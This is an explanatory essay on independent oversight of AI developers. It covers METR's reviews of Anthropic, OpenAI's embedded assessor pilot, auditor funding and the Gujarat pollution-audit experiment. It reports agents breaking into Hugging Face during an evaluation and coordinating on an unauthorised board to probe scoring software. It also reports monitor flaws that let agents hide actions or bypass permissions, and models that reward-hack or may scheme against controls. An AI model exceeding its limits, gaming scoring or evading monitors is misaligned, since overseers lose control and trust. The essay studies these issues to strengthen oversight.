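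METR's terms with Anthropic have varied between reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which dealt with whether models might take harmful actions on their own, METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. In a March 2026 review on the same subject, METR (2026) combined non-public material from Anthropic with its own tests of Opus 4.6, so it did not have to depend entirely on evidence the company had selected.

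In October 2026, METR staff reviewed another part of the August risk report on much stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while the company reviewed their text. But they had read only Anthropic's internal report, so they had seen little beyond the company's own account. The November team saw much more, which also gave Anthropic more to remove. That team had a stronger right to disclose redactions but lost most of its best evidence to them.

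METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but developers supply access and free tokens. In the November assessment, METR used Anthropic's tokens mainly to analyse data. Refusing payment removes the fee as a conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for future access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, could have requested an outside review of the August report. It had not done so when thezvi assessed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he urged the trust to request one next time. A review commissioned by the trust would depend less on the goodwill of Anthropic's management.

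### The case for transparent evidence

Cotra (2026) made a general case against this kind of secrecy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, six weeks before the November report came out. She was responding to proposals for outside groups to audit companies' safety claims and verify their promises to slow down. She considers those roles valuable but thinks the science is not ready for them. An auditor can verify a claim when there is an agreed way to show that it is true or false, and AI companies rarely make such claims about the risk of losing control of their models.

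Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine its overseers. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra concludes that people cannot develop good safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgement, and that researchers first need to see the evidence and argue about it.

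Her employer is an evaluator and stands to gain from stronger rights to publish, but her argument does not depend on trusting METR. It is a reason to give METR less authority, because if only METR and Anthropic can see the evidence, METR's opinion becomes very hard to challenge, even where its staff disagree with one another.

The November report illustrates her point. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. If the records had an obvious meaning, a trustworthy reader could report it and the public would lose little. But when evidence is ambiguous, outsiders who can see it might find a better interpretation or notice an error, as METR did when it found the miscounted survey answer. METR's access to the records gave the public a better-informed opinion, but not evidence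 that other people could test.

Publishing everything would still be a mistake if it gave rivals a faster way to build dangerous models. Anthropic could show the full report to a second evaluator, or to government experts bound to keep it secret, and let them say publicly whether they agree with METR. This would show whether the conclusion depends on one team's judgement, though it would not meet Cotra's standard of open scientific debate. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed a more forceful version, in which Congress would subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi endorsed it.

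McCandlish cited the assessment as an example of why outside evaluators are a good idea, and noted that it was separate from Anthropic's commitment to accept embedded assessors. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, covering how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its policy. To be useful, that analysis would need to define the factor of 2 and give the range of Anthropic's estimates as well as the central figure. METR's comparison of the two August reports is a good reason for someone outside the company to read the unredacted version.

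## Assessors inside the company: OpenAI's breach inquiry and its 2026 pilot

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic covered only how fast the company's research was speeding up. An embedded assessor, who works inside the developer with access to non-public systems and staff, could also find problems the company had not thought to ask about. OpenAI tried several versions of this in 2026. Outside researchers investigated its agents' breach of Hugging Face and spent three weeks testing its monitoring system. In November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations. By early December, one of them was publicly accusing the company of giving it too little access.

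### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then investigated. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI initially gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR's general policy is to refuse payment for risk assessments. The findings came out on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's own report.

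METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and had not authorised the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their activity seemed aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scoring software worked, more than at stealing the answers. Testing a single agent would have revealed little about the attack because it involved so many agents working together.

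The three investigators had six days on site, or at most 18 working days between them. Reading all 70,000 messages and files at one a minute would take one person about 146 eight-hour days, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often left out key details.

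This weakens some findings more than others. A person can read a message that an AI agent flags as important and check what it says, but it is much harder to check that the agent hasn't missed other important messages. The number of messages is therefore more reliable than the conclusion about motive, which depends on interpreting what hundreds of agents wrote. That conclusion could be wrong if the analysis overlooked a group of agents with a different aim.

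More days on site would have helped, but people could not have read everything in a reasonable time. Greenblatt also said researchers lack good ways to understand what groups of AI agents are doing. Future embedded assessors will have the same difficulty, probably with many more records to read.

### Three weeks testing the monitors

On 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the breach to its agents, METR and Redwood Research began a separate exercise inside the company. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

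The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents get around security restrictions and act with the full permissions of the person using them. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

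This exercise is good evidence that embedded assessors can find problems that other reviews would miss. In three weeks, two outsiders who could read the code found ways around OpenAI's monitoring system, while a reviewer with a checklist would have recorded only that the system existed.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood Research had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers can't tell whether anything is missing. OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details of the flaws secret, since an attacker could use them, but that doesn't explain why readers shouldn't know whether it removed anything.

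The summary also came late. METR and Redwood Research finished on 11 August but published on 22 October, seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's customers therefore could not use the findings before that release, although OpenAI could. METR and Redwood both said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

### The September pledges

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would match that commitment and give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

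Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, that OpenAI had agreed to let outsiders assess its unfinished models but had not named a partner or set terms of access.

A week later, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models pursue hidden aims, explained why access during development matters in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that evaluators who see only the final version of a model, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and during that time a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or sabotage the training of its successor.

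Apollo Research also pointed out that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. A test of the model cannot show whether the monitors cover every place where staff use it, or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo Research sells a monitoring product and offers itself as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But METR and Redwood Research's summer exercise supports it.

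"Employee-like" is a vague standard because employees don't all have the same access. METR suggested a more precise one in October. Mother Jones quoted its view that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This would include the training code and the tools the company uses for simulations.

Reuters reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, which is a serious reason to hesitate. METR staff, for example, looked at confidential material from both Anthropic and OpenAI in the same year. A careful evaluator would not pass on secrets deliberately, but may find it hard to forget what one company has tried when asking questions at another.

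### Three dismissals in October

In October OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. They gave their side in a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they defended their conduct and urged the company to keep Altman's promise.

Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the breach inquiry. According to the letter, he needed to communicate closely with the investigators to build trust, and he tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing them. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning easy to monitor. He said he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

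Wang's case was about an executive's email account, which OpenAI had let her access for recruiting. She said the IT department had failed to remove her access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

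These explanations come from people who had just lost their jobs, and OpenAI may have had reasons that the letter leaves out. A company can also reasonably limit what its staff tell outsiders. The letter alone does not show that OpenAI fired Korbak or Balesni for helping evaluators.

But the dismissals could affect embedded assessment even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look, and an employee who has seen METR's main contact lose his job, without knowing which rule he broke, has a reason to tell them less. The three asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would reduce this problem with little effort.

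They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or give outside assessors much narrower access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but the agreements it announced the next month were narrower than what Altman had promised.

### The four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced a first phase of embedded assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models, a field called interpretability research. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work would also support its commitments under a voluntary White House accord.

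Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes as thezvi, quotes OpenAI's announcement and Apollo Research's rules on publication. In the table, a dash means the term is unconfirmed.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | What do a model's internal workings show during training? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored)? |
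| Duration | Four months, with six staff | — | — | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | "Deep access" to models and systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the one run | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Contact with employees | Authorised staff only; formal conversations go on record | Works with OpenAI's researchers | — | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
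| Payment | — | — | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
| Must OpenAI approve the assessor's staff? | — | — | — | Yes |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses | Findings, after redaction | One report, covering released models only |
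| Appeal | Can ask for more access | — | — | OpenAI's executives, then the board's Safety and Security Committee |

METR's agreement gives it the most freedom to choose what to look for. It sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments, within the selected training run and the agreed access. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. The two have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

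Goodfire's task is closer to consulting. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug training runs and improve safety. This may be very useful, since Goodfire can look inside a model instead of relying on what the model writes. But the agreement gives the public less of an independent check than the other three agreements do.

The six people from Apollo Research could do about 24 person-months of work if they were all full-time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, so Apollo's project is several times larger. If it fails to reach a conclusion, restricted access is a more likely cause than a lack of staff time.

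Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which keeps some of the most important evidence from the public. If Transluce had tested the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra under these terms, it could not have published what it found. The rule protects OpenAI's unannounced products, but it also hides problems in models that staff may be using and outsiders don't know about.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise disagreements directly with the committee if OpenAI's management does not resolve them. This strengthens the committee, which otherwise depends heavily on reports from the managers it oversees. The public would still have to trust the committee to act on a serious finding.

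One important improvement on the summer exercise is that the November terms let assessors disclose more about what OpenAI withholds. METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, whereas Apollo Research and Transluce can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the extra access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused.

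### What employees may tell an assessor

Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitors were off for a weekend while agents kept working. Apollo could check the monitoring records for a gap and publish the finding if the records confirmed it. Without access to those records, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo's report could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm an employee's claim, but could not say what the claim was.

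The rule sensibly guards against employees misremembering events or repeating rumours, and a formal statement is easier to hold the company to than a remark in a meeting. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control when an employee's account is the only evidence of a problem. OpenAI also has reasons to be cautious about what it puts in writing, since a formal statement about a monitoring failure could become evidence in a lawsuit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach.

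Under another rule, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved for interviews contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story. Such an employee therefore can't report a concern to the assessors in confidence. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, but an assessor has to know whom to ask for.

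### The gap between the promise and the pilot

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help assessors by telling them what they are missing.

The lack of Slack access is an important limitation because formal documents usually record a decision after the arguments are over. Messages between colleagues can show who objected, which test results worried them and how the plan changed. They also contain personal and commercial information unrelated to safety. OpenAI could limit the exposure of that information by letting assessors search only the channels used by the teams they are assessing.

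Korbak wrote on X that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had employee-level access instead of being "hired to do a specific job". He believed OpenAI was quietly retreating from a promise that went too far. Transluce said that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

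OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of starting with a pilot. Assessors and companies have to learn how to protect secrets, handle interviews and agree on redactions, and a small project is a good way to find the problems. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not finalised the details. But the pilot still falls short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and their projects, but noted that OpenAI had cited the White House accord and omitted Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI could have avoided much of this criticism by saying that the pilot was a step toward the pledge and giving a date for fulfilling the rest of it.

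Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor. Projects need different access, because someone studying a training run needs different records from someone reviewing a set of tests, but there is less reason for the right to publish to vary. If OpenAI gave all four assessors the same rules on redactions and appeals, they would not have to negotiate them individually, and OpenAI could not favour the group that asked for the least.

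### Ties between OpenAI and its assessors

OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who will work inside the company, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to check who enters its building, but the screening also lets it decide which of its assessors have a conflict, and an assessor with ties to a rival would worry it more than one who hoped to work at OpenAI. The terms Transluce listed do not include a cooling-off period for people who move between the two organisations, although Transluce has a separate independence policy.

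People move between these organisations. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, where he worked on alignment evaluations. His career suggests that a former assessor can remain a critic. Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. Such moves spread scarce expertise, but they also create conflicts of interest.

Apollo Research has also worked with OpenAI on the problem it is now assessing. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint studies, including one that tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. This experience should help Apollo know where to look, but it may also make Apollo slower to notice a weakness in a method its own staff helped to study. OpenAI could reduce this risk by having another group check that part of the work.

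OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the offer down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But if Goodfire might still be for sale, it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Its ties to investors could also affect its judgement.

### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic made its promise before OpenAI did, but METR's autumn assessment was separate from that promise. The assessment went further than OpenAI's pilot in some ways, since METR looked at evidence from across the company instead of one training run or set of tests. But METR answered only a question about speed. An assessor looking for misbehaving models would need different records and might need to stay much longer.

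Amodei later published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which Mowshowitz described in *AI #197* as a five-part plan for AI legislation, along with steps Anthropic had taken toward those aims on its own. To compare the two companies' pledges fairly, outsiders would need Anthropic to publish the kind of terms Transluce did, including who can see internal messages, who approves interviews and what an assessor can say about a refusal.

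### Can Apollo answer its question?

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not giving its assessors the access it had promised. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That part was reinforcement learning.

In Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. According to Chen, the assessors had access to the company's largest-ever reinforcement learning run, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision in public while the two were still negotiating.

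Because that run is very large, it is a sensible place to start looking for signs that training has rewarded the wrong behaviour. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader will reward over what the user asked for.

But Apollo has to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.
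- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Records from one reinforcement learning run provide direct evidence about the first claim, but only for part of the training. They provide little evidence about the third claim, because employees use models for real work after training, with different tools and permissions.

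The third claim is also hard to support without a very large number of records. Suppose, for illustration, that a model attempts subversion in one of every 100,000 internal sessions. If Apollo examined 10,000 sessions chosen at random and recognised every attempt, it would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. It would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance. Real attempts may be hard to recognise, and if OpenAI chose the sessions, even a much larger sample could miss them.

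In a memo, Nightingale took a similar view of the pilot, calling Apollo's access insufficient for what Apollo has to assess. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. An inconclusive report would be honest and more useful to the public than a reassuring one based on little evidence. It would also leave OpenAI without outside support for its claim, which gives the company a reason to provide more access before the four months end.

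Neither Meinke nor Chen publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot yet judge who is right. OpenAI agreed that Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo could use that right to publish a list of its requests, with their dates and OpenAI's replies, as Transluce has promised to do.

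## Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat audit experiment

METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for their embedded assessments, but this is unusual. In most industries a company chooses and pays its own auditor, an arrangement called the auditee-pays model. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative on industrial plants in Gujarat, in western India. Plants in the new system could no longer choose or pay their auditors, and engineers rechecked some of the auditors' work. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants polluted less.

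### What changed after Enron

Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron and earned millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid losing a valuable client, as Koivula and Tlaie recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025). Enron's collapse cost thousands of people their jobs and pensions.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may do audits, investigates auditors and fines them. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted rules that restricted what other work auditors could do for the companies they audit and required that work to be disclosed. Three former SEC chairmen had also asked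 Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not.

These rules dealt with consulting income like Andersen's, but companies still hired and paid their auditors. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

Some earlier evidence suggested that fees affect judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. But the agencies may also have differed in their methods or staff. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because chance decides who gets which system.

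### Cheap audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the audit experiment. The High Court then ordered yearly audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

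The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and close a plant that failed to submit an audit report.

Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some people in the industry said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At these prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

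### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the usual one as a control group. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
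- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Rechecking a fifth of the readings is a stronger deterrent than it may seem. If an auditor falsifies one reading, there is a 20% chance that someone will recheck it, but if he falsifies ten, the chance that someone will recheck at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A single mismatch proves little, because pollution varies from day to day, but several in the same direction would be hard to attribute to that variation.

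### How readings just below the limit exposed false reports

The clearest evidence of cheating came from readings of suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in the smoke from a plant's boiler. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported emissions between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, and above the limit at only 7%.

Duflo and colleagues concluded that the auditors had made up readings, because the engineering colleges' rechecks of plants in the control group did not show the same bunching. Only 19% were in the range just below the limit, and 59% were over the limit. If plants had spent just enough on pollution control to stay legal, or officials had set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet, the rechecked readings would also have bunched just below it.

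The rechecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who had not taken a sample could not know that a plant was clean, so a figure just under the limit was probably the safest one to invent.

| Share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

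Across eight air and water pollutants, auditors in the control group reported that about 85% of readings were within the limit, but rechecks found that 56% were. The 29-percentage-point gap is the researchers' estimate of false compliance. Under the new system it shrank to about 5 points, although the table shows some suspicious bunching remained.

Nine audit firms in the first year, and 15 in the second, worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the new system. Since the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, the difference was not simply due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

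### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

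The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in less than 10% of cases when it found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it found one above ten times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to honest reports mainly where they expected the regulator to act.

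The new system also did not address plants that failed to file an audit, a gap it shares with New York's hiring law. In each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed none. The researchers found signs that especially dirty plants in the control group were avoiding the requirement.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, software now assigns the auditors so that neither they nor officials can influence the choice. But 3ie found that the state had not introduced on-site rechecks by 2019, so Gujarat was running a system the experiment had not tested. The pollution boards of two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model and made no changes.

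### How far the results carry over to AI

The experiment can't show which part of the new system helped most, because the researchers tested the parts as a package. The timing of one change suggests that accuracy pay mattered. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, with no similar jump in the control group. The researchers doubted that higher fees alone would have achieved much, because auditors could have just kept the extra money. A central pool would not have been enough either if plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. An AI company that paid into a shared fund but still chose its own assessor could not cite Gujarat as evidence that the arrangement works.

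Rechecking is also harder in AI. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, with the same technology as the auditors. A second team could similarly rerun AISI's Zero Energy test on the same model. But if both teams gave the model too little time or too few tools, they would agree on a result that was too low. Other capabilities are much more expensive to measure twice. To learn whether a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work, for example, evaluators might need to recruit people and watch them for weeks.

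Some questions can't be answered by repeating a measurement. For example, METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before depended on judgements that METR's own staff disagreed about. If a fund paid assessors according to how closely they matched a second team on such questions, it might reward them for guessing what the other team would say.

False reports in AI would also be hard to detect by looking for bunching. The researchers in Gujarat had a numerical limit and hundreds of readings to compare with it. Only about a dozen AI developers have published risk frameworks, and these mostly define capability thresholds in words. A few test scores just below a threshold could easily be a coincidence.

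Random assignment requires several qualified auditors to choose from. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample each year, and more auditors wanted to join the new system than it needed. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. These groups also specialise, with Apollo mainly studying deception and SecureBio biological risks. A random draw for a deception test might include only one or two suitable groups, and a developer could build close ties with them.

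Frequent changes of assessor would waste some of this scarce expertise, because learning how a developer's systems work takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields like this. The shortage would affect random rechecks less, because only the tests have to be chosen at random. One competent team that never did the original assessments could recheck work from the whole industry, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Random rechecks seem the most practical part of the experiment to copy first, at least for tests that a second team can repeat.

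Better reports may also have less effect in AI than in Gujarat, where a regulator could shut plants down. In AI, the developer often decides what to do about a report.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing models. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it. OpenAI had paid for the work, but this became public only in December, when the company announced a record score for its o3 model, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

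Later still, the nonprofit Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Readers who saw the record score in December could find out that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but not that it had most of the solutions.

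Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role, and many of the mathematicians had not known about it. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online post that raised the issue, an Epoch AI staff member said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He added that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train models on the problems.

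OpenAI could have gained an advantage even if it kept that promise. A developer can test many versions of a model on the same problems and keep the changes that raise the score, without training on the answers. Epoch AI's lead mathematician personally believed o3's score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen.

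FrontierMath measures mathematical ability and is not a safety audit. OpenAI's contract also allowed Epoch AI to test any model on the problems and publish the results. The conflict of interest came from both OpenAI's funding and its access to the answers. Prompt disclosure would have helped readers judge the score, but it would not have removed either source. Epoch AI has since promised to disclose sponsorship and data access, and AI evaluators now have a common standard for such disclosures.

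### Six ways to pay an AI assessor

| Source of money | Conflict it removes | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | None | The developer can hire a lenient assessor and drop a strict one |
| No fee, with computing donated by the developer | The assessor earns nothing from a favourable result | The developer still chooses the assessor and supplies what it needs to work |
| Philanthropy | The assessor does not need the developer's money | The assessor may depend on a few donors and their priorities |
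| Voluntary pooled industry fund | No single developer pays its own assessor | Developers can jointly shape the fund's rules or stop contributing |
| Compulsory levy | Developers cannot withdraw the money after a bad result | Developers can lobby over the rate and over who runs the fund |
| Public funding | The assessor has no commercial paymaster | The government has political interests and controls the budget |

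Brundage and colleagues found that AI assessors get most of their money from a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. They declined to recommend any one funding model because there is so little evidence about the alternatives. They saw promise in having insurers pay, although an insurer has less reason to care whether assessments are accurate when a catastrophe would be too large for it to cover.

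METR refuses fees for its risk assessments, which shows that a group can do serious work without them, but such a group still needs money to pay its staff. Many groups rely on philanthropy, and most of that money can come from a single donor. Epoch AI's *Funders*, as it stood in November 2026, listed about $50 million in donations with stated amounts since 2022, about 96% of it from Coefficient Giving. Relying on a donor is less obviously dangerous than relying on a client, because Epoch AI does not assess Coefficient Giving's products. But if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Epoch AI might have to change its own.

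Organizations funded by philanthropy can also have commercial ties. Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It discloses all of this, so readers can take it into account.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million in 2025. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, so even the lower figure could pay for several audits of a company, and the fund would probably run short of assessors before it ran short of money.

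Under the proposal, an independent nonprofit would run the fund, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial money. Companies could also stop contributing if they disliked the results. A levy would prevent this by making payment compulsory. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more assessments.

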